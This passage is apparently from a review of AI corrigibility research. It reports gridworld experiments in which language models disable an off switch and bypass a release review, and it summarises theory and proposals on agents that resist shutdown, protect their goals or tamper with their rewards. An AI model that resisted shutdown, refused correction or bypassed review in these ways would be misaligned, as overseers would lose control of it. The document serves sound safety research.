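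Even with the remedy, if there are several equilibria, interruptions can push the agents towards one of them. The proofs also assume that each agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues expected that neural networks might learn too much from the states that interruptions push the agents into.

### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on text versions of the same grids. The prompt explained how each grid worked without mentioning safety, and described the whisky only as an item worth 5. The model wrote a complete plan of moves for each episode.

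In some conditions its instructions stayed fixed. In others, the model looked back over every three episodes and rewrote a short list of rules for itself, using either the rewards alone or the rewards plus a warning for each dangerous step. In the off-switch grid, the warning came when the model stepped on the button. Each test had three rounds of three episodes, and Gallego ran it three times. The table gives Claude's median reward in the last round, leaving out interrupted episodes in the off-switch grid:

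| Claude's instructions | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 38 (12 steps, over the button) | 1 (drinks) |
| Revised using rewards | 38 (12 steps, over the button) | 44 (walks round) |
| Revised using rewards and warnings | 42 (8 steps, direct) | 44 (walks round) |

Asking the model to reason step by step under fixed instructions did not change these results. With fixed instructions, Claude disabled the switch and drank the whisky, a combination that none of Langlois and Everitt's four methods produced. It could plan around the interruption from the description of the grid, but it had no information about what the whisky would do. Once it could learn from rewards, it behaved like Empirical Sarsa. It did what the designers of both grids wanted only when it was given the warnings.

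That doesn't make it safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. The warnings marked the forbidden act, and Claude's rules afterwards described the button as a hazard and the interruption square as safe. Claude would presumably have needed separate warnings about a different way of preventing interruptions. The lesson was at least robust to false warnings, since Claude's final results in these two grids did not change when Gallego added them to half of the harmless steps.

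Gemini gave the same results as Claude in the whisky grid. In the off-switch grid, it triggered at most one warning per three episodes in the last round, whatever its instructions, so the test shows little about whether warnings changed its behaviour. The results were clearer in a more realistic setting, where the model had to release software and could bypass a review that blocked half of all releases. With fixed instructions, both models typically bypassed the review in all five episodes of the last round, but with warnings neither bypassed it at all.

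#### Models that were told almost nothing

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models much less information. The prompt showed the grid, told the model which symbol it was and listed the four possible moves, but didn't explain the rewards, the squares or the button. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps and could see its last four steps. The average rewards were:

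| Model | Off switch, all episodes | Off switch, safety score | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 | 44.2 |

The safety score is the reward in episodes without an interruption. It is a poor measure of whether a model resists interruption, because an agent that presses the button and then reaches the goal scores 38, only 4 less than one that goes straight to the goal. The low scores of the two GPT models mean that they usually failed to reach the goal. A model that reliably pressed the button and then reached the goal would have scored 38 in both columns, and none of the four came close.

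The high scores of Qwen3-235B-Thinking are no better evidence of safety. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect. The model moved onto the square and, when the interruption held it there, inferred that it had picked up the object.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the whisky grid as nearly solved, but in Gallego's version the best route round the flask takes six steps and earns 44. If the grids are the same, GPT-5-mini must have drunk the whisky in some episodes to average 47.9. The direct route through the flask would earn 51 if the model kept control of its moves, so the average fits a model that drank in a little over half of its episodes with no ill effects. In the original grid, whisky raises the learning program's rate of random exploration, which a language model doesn't have. If the whisky did nothing to these models,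 drinking it was the right choice, and the scores don't show that the models can foresee a loss of control.

#### Whether the theory of learning rules applies

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover either study. Those theorems describe agents that update an estimate after every step until they have tried everything many times. The language models in the studies had fixed weights, and their behaviour came from earlier training and from reasoning about the prompt. Developers have since built better models, so the scores from both studies are a weak guide to what the best models of December 2026 would do.

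Researchers continue to publish other tests of how language models respond to being stopped, including *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of other tasks into shutdown tests. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" in a different sense, where an interruption is a user adding to, revising or withdrawing a request while an agent is working on a website. The six models it tested often kept acting on outdated assumptions. An agent is supposed to take this kind of interruption into account, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted their agent to learn as if it had not been interrupted.

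The theory also applies to GRPO, a method developers use to train language models. GRPO can compare several attempts at a grid, instead of several answers to a question, and make the moves in the better attempts more likely. In this form it doesn't estimate the value of the next state, so developers have no assumed next action to change. By Langlois and Everitt's classification, it belongs with the evolution strategy, which also judges a policy by its total reward. One would therefore expect a model trained this way in the off-switch grid to learn to press the button, as A2C did. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train smaller Qwen models on four of the other grids, but not on the off-switch or whisky grid, so their results don't test this prediction.

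Developers could leave interrupted attempts out of the comparison. In the off-switch grid, this would favour the direct route, which earns 42 instead of 38. But in a more complex task, it would reward a model for provoking an interruption whenever an attempt was going badly, because that attempt would then be excluded. Soares and colleagues' agent had the same incentive when it built an arm to press its own button after the coin landed tails.

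## Agents whose goals can be changed, from 2016 to 2026

A change of goal can affect every later choice an agent makes, whereas an interruption changes its behavior only for a while. An agent that foresees a change of goal has a reason to protect its current one, just as Strotz's committed planner restricts later selves who will want something else. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to reach the goal if its later selves still pursue it. Later work showed that whether an agent has this incentive depends on which goal and which policy it assumes when it evaluates its future.

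### Three ways to value a change to oneself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can rewrite their own programs. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or goal it will have at the next step. If it chooses its current one again, it stays as it is. A goal is a utility function $u$ that gives each history a score between 0 and 1.

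One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives a score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent plays one game per step, multiplies the score of each later game by a further 0.9, and wins 60% of its games. If it types the command, it will have no reason to play well after the current game and will win only 10% of later games. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the choice. Here $u_t$ and $\pi$ are the agent's present goal and policy, $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are the ones it chooses for the next step, and $V$ is the value of everything after that. The subscript in $V_t$ means that value is always measured by the present goal.

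| Agent | Value of an action | Typing the command | Leaving the goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}]$ | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}]$ | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}]$ | 1.5 | 6 |

A *hedonistic* agent judges each later game by the goal it will have at the time. It types the command because it expects a perfect score from then on, which no other plan can beat. Afterwards it may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old goal.

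An *ignorant* agent judges later games by its present goal, but assumes it will play them with its present policy. Typing the command therefore doesn't change the agent's forecast, so it may or may not do so. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it could damage its own program by accident. The name is slightly misleading, because an agent could know exactly what the command would do and still choose by this formula.

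A *realistic* agent also uses its present goal, but correctly predicts how it will play after the change. It expects 0.6 from the current game and only 0.9 from all the later ones, so it does not change its goal. Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that judges changes by its present goal can act optimally without ever modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original goal, however the agent breaks ties.

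The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that the world responds only to the agent's outward actions, not to the program it is running. The proof covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy might act badly in others. It also does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent is the best of the three at pursuing the goal it started with, so if that goal is wrong, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more about their wishes, it would prefer to stop learning. It may even stop itself from exploring, because trying unpromising actions lowers the reward it expects.

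### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed agents whose goals can also change because a user corrects them. The goal is now a reward function with settings $\Theta_t$ at time $t$. A standard agent adds up the rewards it will receive under whatever settings are then in force, so it can gain by changing them. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that an agent at time $k$ should judge every later state $S_t$ by its present settings:

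$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

This removes the hedonistic motive, but it makes the agent time-inconsistent whenever the settings change, because its later selves will judge by the new settings. An agent that *considers* its time-inconsistency predicts that each later self will pursue the goal it has at that time, and plans backwards from the last step, like Strotz's sophisticated planner. An agent that *ignores* its time-inconsistency plans as if its present goal will govern all its later actions, like the naive planner.

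The two kinds of agent behave very differently in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in the area}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the settings should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out reversed by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the settings. Each setting also has its own square, and the agent flips the setting between +1 and −1 by stepping on that square.

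Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the agent has time to push all of them into the area. Once it has finished, the results per step are as follows:

| Agent | What it does | Reward it planned for | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | sets both to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Considers its time-inconsistency | avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores its time-inconsistency | passes the user and gathers the diamond | 2 | 1 |

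The agent that considers its time-inconsistency predicts that it would gather the diamond after meeting the user. The diamond is worth −1 by its present settings, so it walks round the user, even if this takes longer. The agent that ignores its time-inconsistency expects to gather rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the direct route past the user. Its settings then change, and it gathers the diamond, which is the right result for the user but not what the agent predicted.

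However, this agent doesn't seek correction. It meets the user only because the user is on its route. If the user stood a few squares off that route, the agent would go straight to the rocks, because it predicts no benefit from being corrected.

#### Assumptions and costs

Everitt and colleagues state two conditions that must hold for these agents to have the motives described. For both kinds of agent, the settings must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the settings, the agent might change its goal to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's current settings. Under these two conditions, an agent that ignores its time-inconsistency has no reason to cause or prevent changes to its settings.

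An agent that considers its time-inconsistency needs the further assumption that the settings reveal nothing about how the world will respond to its actions. Otherwise it might provoke a correction to learn from the user's reaction. If all three assumptions hold, its only possible motive for influencing its settings is to preserve them.

An agent that is indifferent to corrections is also indifferent to accidents. If a software fault is about to reverse the settings after the user has corrected them, the agent won't use a step to prevent it. An agent that considers its time-inconsistency would prevent the fault, but it would also have prevented the correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect against accidents or to let the user make changes.

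The same choice arises when engineers retrain an agent's model of the world. Suppose the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, stored as a pair of numbers. Before retraining, (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90% confidence that a door is open. After retraining, it might mean 90% confidence that the door is shut, so the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist retraining, even if nobody intends to change its goal.

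### Valuing an action as if the agent will refuse correction

Hudson tries to distinguish corrections from accidents by naming the channels through which people may change the goal. The *corrigibility transformation* starts with any ordinary goal, $G$, and builds a new one in four steps:

1. Each action gets a second part, in which the agent either accepts or refuses any change that people request through an agreed channel during that action. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent no longer gains by taking a detour to prevent requests.
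2. The agent gets its whole reward as soon as it chooses an action, before carrying it out. It cares only about this immediate reward.
3. The reward is the action's long-run value under $G$ if the agent refused, whether it actually refuses or accepts.
4. The agent gets a small bonus, $\delta$, if it accepts.

The new reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is therefore

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G^{\pi^{**}}(s,a_0)+\delta\,\mathbb{I}(i=1),$$

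where $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses, and $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 if it accepts and 0 otherwise. $Q_G$ is the expected total reward by the original goal, and $\pi^{**}$ is the policy that the forecast assumes from the next step on.

The choice of $\pi^{**}$ matters because an agent with the new goal would accept the next request even if it had refused this one. If the agent allowed for that in its forecast, requests would still lower the value of an action, and it would again have a reason to prevent them. With $\pi^{**}$, the agent therefore assumes that, as long as it has the new goal, it will act as the best policy for $G$ would, including by refusing later requests. If its goal changes in some other way, it assumes that it will pursue whatever goal it then has. The agent thus ignores its time-inconsistency when changes come through agreed channels and considers it for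 every other kind of change, so it has a reason to protect its goal from faults and strangers but not from the people entitled to correct it.

In Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid, the direct route is worth 42 without an interruption, the detour over the button that disables interruptions 38, and an interrupted run −100. Suppose that people now send a shutdown request on half of the direct runs, the agent can refuse it, and the agent chooses its whole route at once. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

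| Route and response | Under the original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 42 | 42 |
| Direct, accept | −29 | 43 |
| Over the button, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Over the button, accept | 38 | 39 |

With the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses shutdown requests. If engineers merely forbid it to refuse, it goes over the button, because that route scores 38 and the direct one scores −29. If they give it a large reward for each shutdown, it may linger where requests are likely. After the transformation, it does best by going straight to the goal and accepting any request on the way. The bonus doesn't affect its choice of route, because it can accept requests on either one.

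#### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if it were certain that no request through an agreed channel would change its goal. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation turns any *basic* goal into a corrigible one. A goal is basic if it places no value in itself on which goal the agent has.

By the same theorem, until the first request, an agent with the new goal can achieve the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. This part of the theorem requires that an action lead to the same outcomes whichever goal the agent has. This requirement is not met if people treat agents differently because of their goals, as in Bell and colleagues' Newcomblike environments. Hudson expects such differences to favour corrigible agents, since people will probably be more willing to cooperate with them.

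The guarantee of equal performance necessarily ends at the first request, because an agent that accepts being shut down will usually achieve less of its original goal than one that refuses. The transformation also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when doing so wouldn't set back its goal, so engineers must make sure that any interference with the channel sets the goal back at least slightly.

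An agent could also evade correction by building another agent that refuses to be corrected. Hudson extends the transformation with a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible, but the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create them. For today's systems, that list might include training a neural network with an incorrigible goal.

#### Shutdown squares and unripe fruit

Hudson tested the transformation on a grid where an agent had to cross two squares to reach a goal worth 32. Each square shut the agent down 90% of the time unless it had first pressed a button to disable that square. One square represented an agreed channel for shutdown requests, which the agent could also refuse. The other represented an accident, which the agent could avoid only by pressing the button. The right behaviour was to disable the accident square, leave the other active and accept shutdown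 requests.

Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. When both squares were active at the start, the numbers of trained agents that did each thing were:

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Reached the goal | Disabled the agreed channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 56 | 7 |
| Large reward for accepting | 6 | 55 | 7 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 | 31 | 40 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 57 | 7 | 2 |

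A request came only 90% of the time, so with 57 shutdowns, the transformed agents accepted almost every request they received. When both squares were inactive, all 64 reached the goal. The agents that couldn't refuse usually disabled the channel instead, as expected from the argument about forbidding refusal.

The comparison with large rewards is less informative. The best plan for those agents was to step back onto the square until a request came, but they walked on to the goal and usually refused. They had evidently not learned to maximise their reward, so the test doesn't show what a better-trained agent would do.

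In a second grid, agents gathered ripe and unripe fruit. If an agent picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received a request to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Standard agents refused the change in about 95% of test runs. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, and also picked a third fewer ripe fruits than standard agents. When fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted the change in 98% of runs, about the same as agents with a large reward for accepting. When fruit was scarce, transformed agents accepted in 95% of runs, and agents with the large reward accepted in 74%.

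Hudson also found that three language models rarely disabled a monitor when prompted to act as though they would disable it but not to actually disable it, though such a prompt is close to a plain prohibition.

### Comparing only runs of equal length

Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long. Such an agent would rather collect ten coins in five steps than nine in five steps, but has no preference between either of these and any outcome that takes eight steps. The proposal doesn't need a special channel or a way to refuse.

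Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. It acts roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. Suppose an agent will collect 10 coins if people shut it down early and 50 if they shut it down late, and each is equally likely. By giving up one coin, it can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 99%. An ordinary agent would give up the coin, because its average would rise from 30 coins to 48.6. Thornley's agent compares 10 coins with 9 for an early shutdown, and 50 with 49 for a late one. Giving up the coin is worse in both cases, so it doesn't interfere with the shutdown.

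#### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents on grids with a reward that falls when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. To do well, the agent has to vary the length at random and make good use of whatever time it has. The researchers measured these two qualities separately. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the lengths,

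$$-\sum_l P(l\mid\pi)\log_2 P(l\mid\pi),$$

which is highest when every length is equally likely. *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects in runs of each length with the most that any policy could expect in that time:

$$\sum_l P(l\mid\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{coins}\mid l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l^*}[\text{coins}\mid l]}.$$

Here $\pi_l^*$ is the best policy for a run of length $l$. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

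Choosing lengths at random is not the same as refusing to pay for a longer run, and researchers have to check whether one leads to the other. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. An online summary with the same title, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports that the networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning method. The researchers then gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred:

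| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Problems where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after | 0.23 | 0% |

The training carried over only partly to the new problems. A fully neutral agent would never pay, but these models would still pay about a quarter of the time if they chose each option with the probability they gave it. They would almost never pay if they always chose the most likely option.

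#### What the comparison leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents trained this way can perform badly while scoring well on usefulness. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, but an agent can press a button to add three more and collect an extra coin. A standard agent always presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both can get the highest usefulness score, because each run is compared only with others of the same length. If the short run gave 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and the standard agent 100.

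Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The tax dodger ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

This loss is partly intended, because an agent that presses the button delays its own shutdown to collect more coins. People who wanted the extra coins could lengthen the run themselves. Thorstad's objection is more serious for work whose value depends on the agent deciding how long to continue. Thorstad also argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions and evidence, so developers may be giving up performance to solve a problem they don't have.

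Hudson raises the same worry about performance and adds that the method doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose an agent has one step left after the command and a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing beyond it. It can use that step to make a machine safe, worth 5 if it then stops, or to start a project, worth 100 if it continues. With the true probabilities, the first option is worth about 5 and the second 0.1. If the agent gives stopping and continuing equal weight, the options are worth 2.5 and 50, so it starts the project and leaves the machine unsafe.

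Thornley argues that agents of this kind would be useful and easy to shut down. The coin example supports this for an agent deciding whether to give something up for a later shutdown. It doesn't address Hudson's point, which is about how an agent uses its remaining time when its forecast gives too much weight to surviving.

### Learning from refusals that never happen

Hudson's agent makes its forecasts as if it will refuse requests, but it is supposed to accept them. When nobody sends a request, a policy of accepting and a policy of refusing lead to the same result, so the agent can learn about both from ordinary experience. To learn what happens after it refuses a request, it has to actually refuse some, and refusals become rarer as training succeeds. Off-policy evaluation has the same difficulty with actions that are missing from the data.

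Hudson dealt with this in the shutdown grid by first training the agents on 512 runs in which they always refused. Another suggestion is to let an agent sometimes refuse during training even when it has chosen to accept. Orseau and Armstrong's agents likewise had to ignore some presses of the button to learn their task. This is harmless in a simulation, but developers may not want a powerful agent to practise refusing real shutdown requests.

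A simulation may also give the wrong answer, because people would probably not accept a refusal. They might cut the power. The transformation makes the agent disregard changes through agreed channels, but cutting the power isn't one of them, so the risk still lowers the value of the direct route. In the off-switch example, let $q$ be the probability that people stop the agent by force after it refuses, again leaving it with −100. The direct route is then worth

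$$42-\tfrac12\times142\,q=42-71q.$$

If $q$ is above about 6%, this is less than the 38 from the detour, so the agent goes over the button and disables interruptions before anyone can send a request. It would have accepted the request if one had come. Holtman's factory agent had a similar motive, because its compensation depended on how people would treat an imaginary agent that disobeyed them. To prevent this, engineers have to base the forecast on the assumption that people will tolerate refusals.

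The predictor may also favour actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete so that one gains exactly what the other loses. This keeps their incentive to be accurate but removes their incentive to favour particular actions.

#### Whether the assumption lasts

An agent that learns about itself can lose the useful false assumption that its goal won't change. If it predicts its later actions from its past ones, as Self-AIXI does, it will learn from its record of corrections that its goal can change, and it may then start to protect that goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency, while some versions of Sarsa may take it into account. Engineers who want an agent to ignore time-inconsistency therefore have to build the assumption into how the agent values its actions, where experience can't correct it.

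The agent may also have no reason to keep the assumption. Hudson proves that the transformation gives an agent no incentive to tamper with its goal, partly because the reward arrives before any tampering could take effect. But the formula leaves the agent indifferent to restoring its original goal, $G$, after which it would refuse corrections. Since $\pi^{**}$ already assumes that the agent will act as if it had $G$, the forecast stays the same if the new goal turns back into $G$. An action that restored $G$ with no other effect on reward would therefore earn as much as one that left the agent corrigible. Hudson's penalty for creating incorrigible agents could prevent this if engineers included changes to the agent itself on the list of forbidden actions.

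#### What the agent fails to prepare for

Hudson's agent values each action as if it will keep its goal, so, like Holtman's, it doesn't prepare for being corrected or shut down. It may use up materials it will need after a correction, or leave a job half finished in a state that is dangerous if it is shut down. Hudson suggests putting such concerns into the original goal, and acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. The agent could also block a channel as a side effect.

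To prepare for a new goal, an agent has to expect that its goal may change. Everitt and colleagues describe one way for an agent to expect this without having a reason to resist the change. In *direct learning*, the agent always aims to do what the user really wants, and it treats instructions as evidence about that. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it trusts the user's corrections. While it is unsure, it can avoid actions that would be bad under any of the goals it might turn out to have.

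An agent that learns what its user wants from instructions may seek information too aggressively, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a correction that it judges to be uninformative. This is sensible if the correction is mistaken. But the agent's judgement depends on its designers' assumption about how instructions relate to the user's wishes, and the agent can't test that assumption because it never observes those wishes directly. Agents that use a counterfactual reward function don't need the assumption, but they can ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

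Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that uses direct learning but ignores, when planning, the possibility that people will change the way it learns. It would still plan for what it might learn about the user's wishes. If it began to dismiss valid corrections, people could replace its learning process with one that always adopts the latest instructions, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.
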